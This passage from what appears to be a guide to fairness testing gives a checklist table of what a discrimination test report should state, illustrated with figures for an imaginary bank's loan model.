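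### What a test report should state

Most of the misunderstandings above arise because a report leaves out something the reader needs. The examples in this checklist are for an imaginary bank's loan model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which system the tester ran, and when | Loan model 3.2, 4–6 May, no updates during the test |
| What access the tester had | Decisions and probabilities, plus 3,000 past applications |
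| What counts as discrimination | Switching race (two values) changes the decision |
| Which inputs are allowed | 12 attributes, minimum age 18, years of work no more than age minus 18 |
| Which implementation and settings the tester used | Aequitas, the bank's own version, step size 1, five random seeds |
| How much testing the tool did | 10,000 random draws and 50,000 search steps, 120,000 model runs, 40 minutes on one processor |
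| How common discrimination is among possible inputs | 81 of 10,000 random draws, or 0.81% (95% interval 0.65% to 1.0%) |
| How many cases the search found, and how the tester counted them | 9,400 hits in 50,000 steps, including 6,100 different pairs |
| How varied the cases are | All but 12 pairs involve southern applicants with high savings |
| How severe the worst case is | Switching race lowers the approval probability by 38 percentage points |
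| How the model treats real applicants | None of 3,000 past applicants failed, so the upper 95% limit is about 0.1% |
| What the test didn't cover | Proxies for race, such as district |
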